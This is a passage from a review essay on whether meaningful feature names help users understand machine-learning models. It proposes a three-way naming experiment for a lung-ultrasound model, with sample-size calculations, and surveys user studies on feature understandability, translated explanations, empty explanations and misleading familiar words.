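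$$4 \times e^{-0.53} \approx 2.35$$

which is an accuracy of about 70%. So the data are compatible with a loss of ten percentage points as well as with no loss at all. "No significant difference" here means only that the study couldn't tell.

Users may do badly with anonymised features because they don't know what the features mean, or just because the labels are hard to tell apart and remember. The features might also be so complex that correct names wouldn't have helped.

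### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would compare three kinds of label for the same features of the same model: correct names, neutral labels, and wrong names. The correct names should come from cognitive task analysis and should already have passed the checks for fit; otherwise the researchers would be testing bad names. For lung ultrasound, Smith and colleagues' sessions with two doctors supply starting terms, such as "pleural line" and "lung pulse". The wrong names should be plausible terms from the same list, attached to the wrong features. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that some names were wrong, and none of the participants' answers should affect a patient.

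Wrong names are worth the trouble because they separate the meaning of a name from its other advantages:

| Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About the same with all three labels | Users ignored the labels |
| Correct names best, wrong names worst | Users relied on what the names mean |
| Correct and wrong names equally good, neutral labels worse | Words are easier to remember and tell apart than numbers |
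| Correct names and neutral labels equally good, wrong names worse | Correct names add little, but a wrong one does harm |

Each participant would do at least three of the tasks described earlier: predicting the output, changing an input to reach a target, and judging whether the model's reason is sound. The researchers need to know the right answer to the last task, so they could train one version of the model to rely on the movement of the pleural line and another to rely on a mark that the scanner prints on some images, then ask participants which version deserves trust. Half of the participants would be doctors with ultrasound training and half would have none. Names would probably help the doctors most when they judge the model's reason, and would help little with adding up contributions, whoever does it. For people without training, a term such as "lung pulse" may just be another word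 to look up, like "windy" in the alien studies.

Example images are the hardest part of the design, because a trained doctor who sees where in the clip "Feature 3" is active may immediately recognise the pleural line and supply the missing name. The researchers could run the experiment once without images, to measure the effect of the labels alone, and once with them, to measure what names add in a realistic program. Both times, they should ask participants afterwards what they thought each feature was.

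Two existing studies offer precedents for other parts of the procedure. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) first tested 50 people to find out whether the task was hard enough to leave room for improvement, then randomly assigned 240 people to two explanation techniques or a baseline. Without such a pilot, the task might be so easy that every group gets nearly everything right, which would make names seem useless. The researchers also registered their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), participants saw explanations for two cases in a learning phase and then judged six new cases without explanations. Adding a test without explanations would show whether names help people remember what they have learned about a model.

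#### How many people it would take

Suppose that users get 70% of the answers right with neutral labels and 80% with correct names. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the 5% significance level. If each person answers one question, the number needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.7(0.3) + 0.8(0.2)\big]}{(0.8-0.7)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.37}{0.01} \approx 290$$

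The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. Three kinds of label and two levels of expertise make six groups, which require about 1,740 participants in total. Of these, 870 would have to be trained doctors, more than any research team is likely to find.

Asking each person several questions helps, though less than one might hope, because one person's answers resemble each other. If each participant answers $m$ questions and the correlation between answers from the same person is $\rho$, the number of answers has to grow by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 12 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3.2, and each group needs

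$$\frac{290 \times 3.2}{12} \approx 78$$

people. That still means 234 doctors. If each doctor instead sees all three kinds of label, attached to different features, differences between doctors matter much less and the number falls further. The price is that a doctor who has just seen "pleural line" and "lung pulse" will find it easier to guess what "Feature 3" might be, so the researchers would need to vary the order and check whether it affects the results. They would also need a good number of features. An experiment with four features and a thousand participants could say a lot about those four.

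Testing whether names help doctors more than untrained people is harder still, because it requires comparing two differences. Detecting a ten-point gap between the two effects takes about twice as many people in each of the four groups, or about 580 per group if each person answers one question.

#### Showing that names are not needed

An ordinary significance test can support the claim that names help, but a non-significant result doesn't show that they are unnecessary, because a small enough study will miss almost any difference. Suppose 24 of 30 people are right with names and 21 of 30 without. The ten-point difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +32 points, so names might help a great deal or be slightly harmful.

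A team that wants to leave names out needs a non-inferiority test. Before collecting data, the team sets a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy it would accept. It can conclude that neutral labels are good enough only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. In the example, the upper end of the interval is 32 points, which is above any sensible margin, so the team could not draw that conclusion. An equivalence test also requires that neutral labels are not better than names by more than the margin, so it is the right test for the claim that names make no difference either way.

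The margin largely determines the cost. If the true accuracy is 80% with either label and the margin is ten points, each group needs about 250 people who answer one question each. With a margin of five points, the number is

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times \big[0.8(0.2) + 0.8(0.2)\big]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}000$$

A ten-point margin would be harmless in a game with invented plants. But even a five-point margin may be too wide when doctors use an explanation to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, because it would allow one more mistake in every 20 judgements.

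## What users gain from features they understand

Researchers have also made features easier to understand and measured what users gain. Users may do a task better, such as choosing when to claim a pension. They may understand the model better, so that they can predict its output or say why a feature matters. Or they may only be more satisfied with the explanation and trust the model more. A gain in one doesn't guarantee a gain in the others, and several of the studies below measured only satisfaction or preference.

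### Choosing features that people understand

Rossberg and colleagues tried leaving confusing features out of the model. They used two public datasets, one on whether telephone customers switch companies and one on whether patients smoke. They first had members of the public rate each feature on a questionnaire with eight statements. Five are about understanding, such as "I know what this feature measures." The other three are about whether the feature is important, whether its influence is fair and whether the model should use it.

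A feature's score is its average rating, so it reflects both comprehension and approval. Someone who knows what "gender" means but objects to its use will lower its score. About 30 people rated each feature, and most features did fairly well, with averages between 3.52 and 4.52 out of 5 for the telephone data and between 2.94 and 4.00 for the medical data. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that some raters overestimated their understanding or wanted to look good. "Hearing (right)" scored fairly low, perhaps because people understood the words but not the units.

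The researchers then ranked the features by how much they helped a random forest predict the outcome and cut off the list where importance levelled out. This left nine telephone features and eight medical ones. From these they kept the five that people understood best. A comparison model used the five most important features, regardless of how well people understood them.

| Dataset | Five most important | Five best understood among the important ones |
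|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Tenure, online backup, online security, tech support, contract | Internet service, tech support, total charges, monthly charges, contract |
| Medical | GTP (a liver enzyme), serum creatinine, height, gender, haemoglobin | Height, age, gender, haemoglobin, weight |

Choosing understandable features hardly affected accuracy compared with another model that was also limited to five features. Balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight, differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in either dataset. The five-feature limit itself probably reduced accuracy more. On the medical data, a random forest using all 24 features averaged 83%, while both five-feature models reached about 75.5%.

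For the test, a program turned each model's SHAP values into a sentence, for example that a customer will probably leave because the contract is month-to-month and the monthly charges are above average. One group of 59 people rated explanations one at a time on ten statements, which gave each explanation a total score between 10 and 50. Another group of 60 saw two explanations of the same case side by side and picked the one they understood better.

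The separate ratings favoured the understandable features by 1.03 points for the telephone data and 0.08 points for the medical data, and neither difference was significant. The side-by-side choices favoured them clearly, by 185 to 115 and by 200 to 100. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the rating scale, which nobody has validated, was too noisy and the sample too small. Sample size is a weak explanation for the medical result, because the 95% confidence interval runs only from 0.8 points against the understandable features to 1.0 point in their favour, on a scale that spans 40 points. People who saw one explanation at a time, as users of a real program normally do, apparently rated "serum creatinine" about as highly as "weight", and preferred "weight" only when they could compare.

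Participants did not have to use an explanation or answer questions about its content, so the study is evidence about preference. Rossberg and colleagues list measuring objective comprehension as future work.

### Translating features for lay users and property experts

A program can also keep the model's features and translate them for the reader, as Pyreal does when it reverses transforms such as standardisation. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on models of Californian house prices and students' exam results. The untranslated explanation of a house price might list a median income of 1.23 and treat latitude and longitude as separate influences. Pyreal's version gives an income of $34,231 and the name of the neighbourhood.

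The 94 participants included 30 who had worked in real estate. Everyone saw translated explanations for one dataset and untranslated ones for the other, and rated the usefulness of each from 1 to 5:

| Participants | Translated | Untranslated |
|---|---|---|
| No property experience, little experience with data (28) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| No property experience, more experience with data (36) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
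| Property experience, house prices only (30) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

People with little experience of data, Pyreal's intended users, benefited most. Those with more experience rated the untranslated version higher. The result for the property experts is hard to interpret because Zytek and colleagues give no significance test for the gap of 0.16, and each expert saw house prices in only one version, which leaves two groups of roughly 15 to compare. If the experts' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.6 points either way.

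Of the 19 experts who commented on untranslated charts, 13 did not understand a feature or its value. One wondered whether −0.62 bedrooms meant a home with less than one room. Of the 10 who commented on translated charts, five were still confused, and three of these thought each entry described a single house rather than a whole block. One was unsure why there were 190 bedrooms. The feature had a plain name and a natural unit, but the experts misread it because they knew the property trade, where people usually talk about single houses.

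The study's one result about users' understanding of the model comes from comments by lay users with little data experience. Zytek and colleagues found seven objections to the model's reasoning in comments on translated explanations, for instance that income had too much influence on the price, and one in comments on untranslated explanations. This is a good sign, because people can object only to reasoning they can follow. But the researchers did not check whether the objections were right or ask participants to predict anything.

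In a second study, 20 new participants chose between the two versions side by side. Those with little data experience picked the translated version in 110 of 120 pairs, and those with more experience picked it in 61 of 80. The more experienced participants in the first study had leaned towards the untranslated version. As with Rossberg and colleagues' explanations, direct comparison gave a much more favourable result than separate ratings. One reason may be that readers who see both versions can use the clear one to understand the other, and can easily guess which is meant to be the improvement.

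### Explanations that please without helping

Neither study shows whether people learned more from the explanations they preferred. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, measured satisfaction and performance in the same people. Their 189 participants decided at what age someone should start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. People who claim later get larger monthly payments but for fewer years. A published calculator supplied the best age for each case.

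Participants practised on ten scenarios and saw the right answer after each. One group saw only the answer, another also got an uninformative explanation, and the third got the answer with a useful explanation. For a couple who will both die fairly young, the useful explanation was that they should claim early to receive payments for more years. The uninformative one was that each spouse's insurance amount, age and lifespan "work together to determine the best times to file". All groups then did ten new scenarios without help.

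| Average error in years | No explanation | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In the test, useful explanations led to significantly smaller errors and larger bonus payments than empty ones, which were no better than none. Compared with no explanation, useful explanations made a significant difference to bonuses but not to errors (p = 0.073).

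The empty explanation for the couple names the right features in language that participants could follow, with a box of definitions on the screen, but it leaves out how each feature affects the answer. An explanation that reads "the model considered the pleural line" would be empty in the same way, even if experts had chosen the name carefully.

Participants were equally satisfied, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, with the program that gave empty explanations and the one that gave useful ones. But only one of the three statements used to measure satisfaction was about the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the program. When Shymanski and colleagues asked whether the explanations had helped, the ratings for the two kinds did not differ significantly, but they could not be shown to be equivalent either. People who gave higher ratings on this question also tended to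 make smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.32). However, they had seen their errors by then, so they may have been rating their own success.

If a study only asks users what they like, a team could approve an explanation that teaches them nothing. A team that tests feature names from experts should score users' answers separately from their ratings. It could also include an explanation that mentions the named features but leaves out their effects. If users rate this as highly as the full explanation, the ratings don't measure what the team wants to know.

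### More trust without better predictions

An interface for explaining a pedestrian-detection system also increased users' trust and acceptance without measurably improving their ability to predict what the system would do. The interface used a causal model to describe the detector's output and presented it as a narrative with several kinds of display. Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019) tested it with 22 participants in *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in prediction. If there really was none, the interface made people more willing to rely on the detector without giving them a better idea of when it would fail.

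The abstract does not mention cognitive task analysis. One member of the team worked at Roth Cognitive Engineering, and the team presented the study at a conference on naturalistic decision making, the field that produced the critical decision method for interviewing experts. Such interviews may therefore have shaped the interface, but there is no good reason to treat the result as evidence for or against feature names obtained from them.

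A later paper from the project, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), explains why the team wanted a causal model. A detector takes in pixels, but a person wants to know whether it would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothes. The causal model's inputs are therefore quantities that people already understand, such as clothing colour, height and position.

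The same approach did better in a study with the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants, who had already played the game for 50 to 100 hours, defended a base and could choose when to use an AI helper that was good in some situations and bad in others. After studying the explanations, they had a better idea of when the helper would do well, and their scores went up. Practice may account for part of the gain, because participants played alone first, then with the helper, and got the explanations last. However, the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. Druce and colleagues publish the full figures elsewhere.

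### Familiar words that predict the opposite

What users believe about a feature from its name can conflict with how the model uses it. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied this in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, using classifiers that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative. Each feature is a single familiar word. "Problems" predicts a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". "Fit" predicts a negative review of a car part, because people rarely mention the fit unless it was bad. "Minutes" predicts a positive review for car parts, because reviewers describe installing them in minutes, but a negative review for pet products, because reviewers describe them breaking within minutes.

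The researchers recruited 300 people and gave each of them four such words. Participants had to say which kind of review the word predicts, describe situations in which a reviewer would use it that way, and decide whether the model should treat it as strong evidence. One group worked from intuition alone. The others had one or two of these tools:

- a pie chart of the positive and negative reviews that contain the word
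- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that contain it
- short phrases in which the word often occurs, sorted by sentiment, with sample reviews

Without tools, participants chose the right direction 50% of the time, the same as guessing. In 25% of their answers, they chose the right direction and also accepted the word as strong evidence. So in about half of the answers with the right direction, participants still thought the model should ignore the word, even though the classifiers became significantly less accurate without it. Statements about whether a model should use a feature, like those in Rossberg and colleagues' questionnaire, could lead a team to remove such words.

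Qu and colleagues picked words that a language model had judged to be ambiguous or to point the wrong way, and left out obvious ones such as "great", so the 50% figure does not mean that names usually mislead. If every word had pointed the wrong way and participants had followed it, they would have scored well below 50%. On average, then, the familiar meaning of these words did not help participants, and for some words it was presumably harmful.

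The table shows which tools led to significantly better results than intuition:

| Tool | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as evidence | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No (p = 0.056) | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart shows the direction, and it would do so just as well if the word were called "Feature 3". People who had only the chart could predict what the feature did without understanding it. They were no better than the first group at explaining why anyone would use the word that way, and they didn't find the system more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. The reviews had nearly the opposite effect, probably because equal numbers of positive and negative examples don't show which kind is more common. The two combinations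 with a pie chart also improved the ratings, though no tool made participants more confident in their answers.

People are also quick to invent reasons. Qu and colleagues cite a study by Schuff and colleagues in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews, and participants made up explanations for why those words mattered. Researchers can make the same mistake about a program's behaviour. Druce and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Amidar, and it seemed to dodge its enemies with some skill. They expected to produce explanations such as "It went west to avoid the enemy". But when they removed some or all of the enemies, which should have made the game easier, the program's score collapsed. It had memorised moves that worked in situations from its training, and the people watching had assumed it was avoiding enemies.

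A learned feature with a correct name can mislead in this way too. Suppose that Unit 37 responds to the pleural line, but a large, bright line makes the model more likely to predict a pneumothorax because the staff who recorded the clips zoomed in whenever they suspected one. The name could pass every check that it fits the feature, and a doctor who reads "pleural line" would still assume that the prediction is based on sliding. To prevent this, the explanation could show which diagnosis the feature favours, how often each diagnosis occurs when the feature is active, and a few clips with each diagnosis.

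### Categories and numbers

Some features may be easier to use than others for reasons unrelated to their names. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people predict whether an app would judge a driver to be over the legal alcohol limit. The app used five features with everyday names. Two were categorical (gender and whether the stomach was full or empty) and three were continuous (units of alcohol, body weight and drinking time). Participants made 40 predictions with feedback, then 40 on new cases without it.

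Participants were generally more accurate on the categorical features, especially in the second phase. They improved between the two phases only on these features, whichever explanation they had received. All five feature names were equally familiar, so familiarity can't explain the difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of distinct values may matter more than the type of feature. In their materials, drinking time had 60 values, weight had 36 and gender had two, and accuracy in the second phase fell as the number of values rose. However, participants also did better on gender than on stomach fullness, though both have two values.

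The way the researchers chose the questions may also have contributed to the advantage of categorical features. For each question about a feature, they used a case in which changing that feature would reverse the app's decision. A woman normally reaches a higher blood alcohol level than a man of the same weight who drinks the same amount, so changing the gender can reverse the decision only for a woman over the limit or a man under it. Anyone who noticed this could answer every gender question correctly from the gender alone, but no such rule works for a weight of 75 kg. The advantage could be smaller for cases chosen at random.

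Feature type, meaning whether a feature is categorical or numeric, is a serious rival explanation for any benefit that researchers attribute to names. It can't explain the preferences in Rossberg and colleagues' study, where three of the understandable telephone features and four of the alternatives are categorical, and each medical set has only one categorical feature. It could explain part of Pyreal's advantage, because the program replaced two coordinates with a neighbourhood name. An experiment on names should therefore compare "lung pulse: present" with "Feature 8: present" rather than with "Feature 8: 0.62".

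Warren and colleagues also compared types of explanation. One group read counterfactuals, such as that a driver would have been under the limit after three units instead of four. Another read causal explanations, such as that he was over the limit because he drank four units, and a control group was told only the decision. Accuracy was 63.6% with counterfactuals, 61.4% with causal explanations and 59.0% in the control group, and only the difference between counterfactuals and the control was significant. Causal explanations may have helped users slightly, but they had the lowest satisfaction score, at 22.8 points, compared with 27.8 for counterfactuals and 25.9 for the decision alone.

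### Are feature lists only clues?

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* that a list of features gives users a clue to how a system works but doesn't tell them what they really want to know, which is why the system did one thing instead of another, what it can get wrong and how to anticipate its errors. Users find the answers by making sense of cases for themselves. In support, the team cites research on learning in which people remembered material better when they had thought about its meaning, and understood complex systems better when they explained them to themselves.

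Hoffman and colleagues rank explanations on seven levels by how much they support such reasoning. Features, including those marked on a heat map, are at level 1. Examples of successes are at level 2. Examples of failures are higher, at level 3, because a failure can disprove a wrong idea that fits the successes. The system's reasoning is at level 4, and a diagnosis of its failures is at level 5.

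A named feature is still at level 1. A doctor can't tell from Unit 37's name, "pleural line", when the model fails. But the name helps with the higher levels, because a doctor who sees a misclassified clip can ask whether the line was blurred or the probe slipped. Without a name, the doctor would first have to figure out from examples what the unit represents.

The results on empty explanations support the argument. Participants who read only which features mattered did no better than those who read no explanation, but participants who also learned how the features affected the answer did better than those who read only the names. The study of unintuitive words is also consistent with the argument, since people needed phrases from real reviews to explain why "problems" is a good sign.

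For some tasks, though, a clue is enough, such as predicting the direction of a feature's effect, as the pie chart shows. More support also doesn't reliably improve understanding. The counterfactuals in the alcohol study addressed the question "Why this and not that?", but they raised accuracy by less than five percentage points compared with showing the decision alone. The pedestrian interface combined a causal model, a narrative and several displays, but its users still couldn't predict the detector's behavior any better.

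The order of the levels comes from theory. Hoffman and colleagues applied their scale to published systems and found that many offer only low-level explanations. This shows that such explanations are common, but not that users would do better with higher-level ones. To test this for ultrasound, a team could give some doctors only the named features and others the same features with examples of clips the model got wrong. If higher-level explanations do help, the second group should be better at spotting the model's errors on new clips, whichever version the doctors say they prefer.
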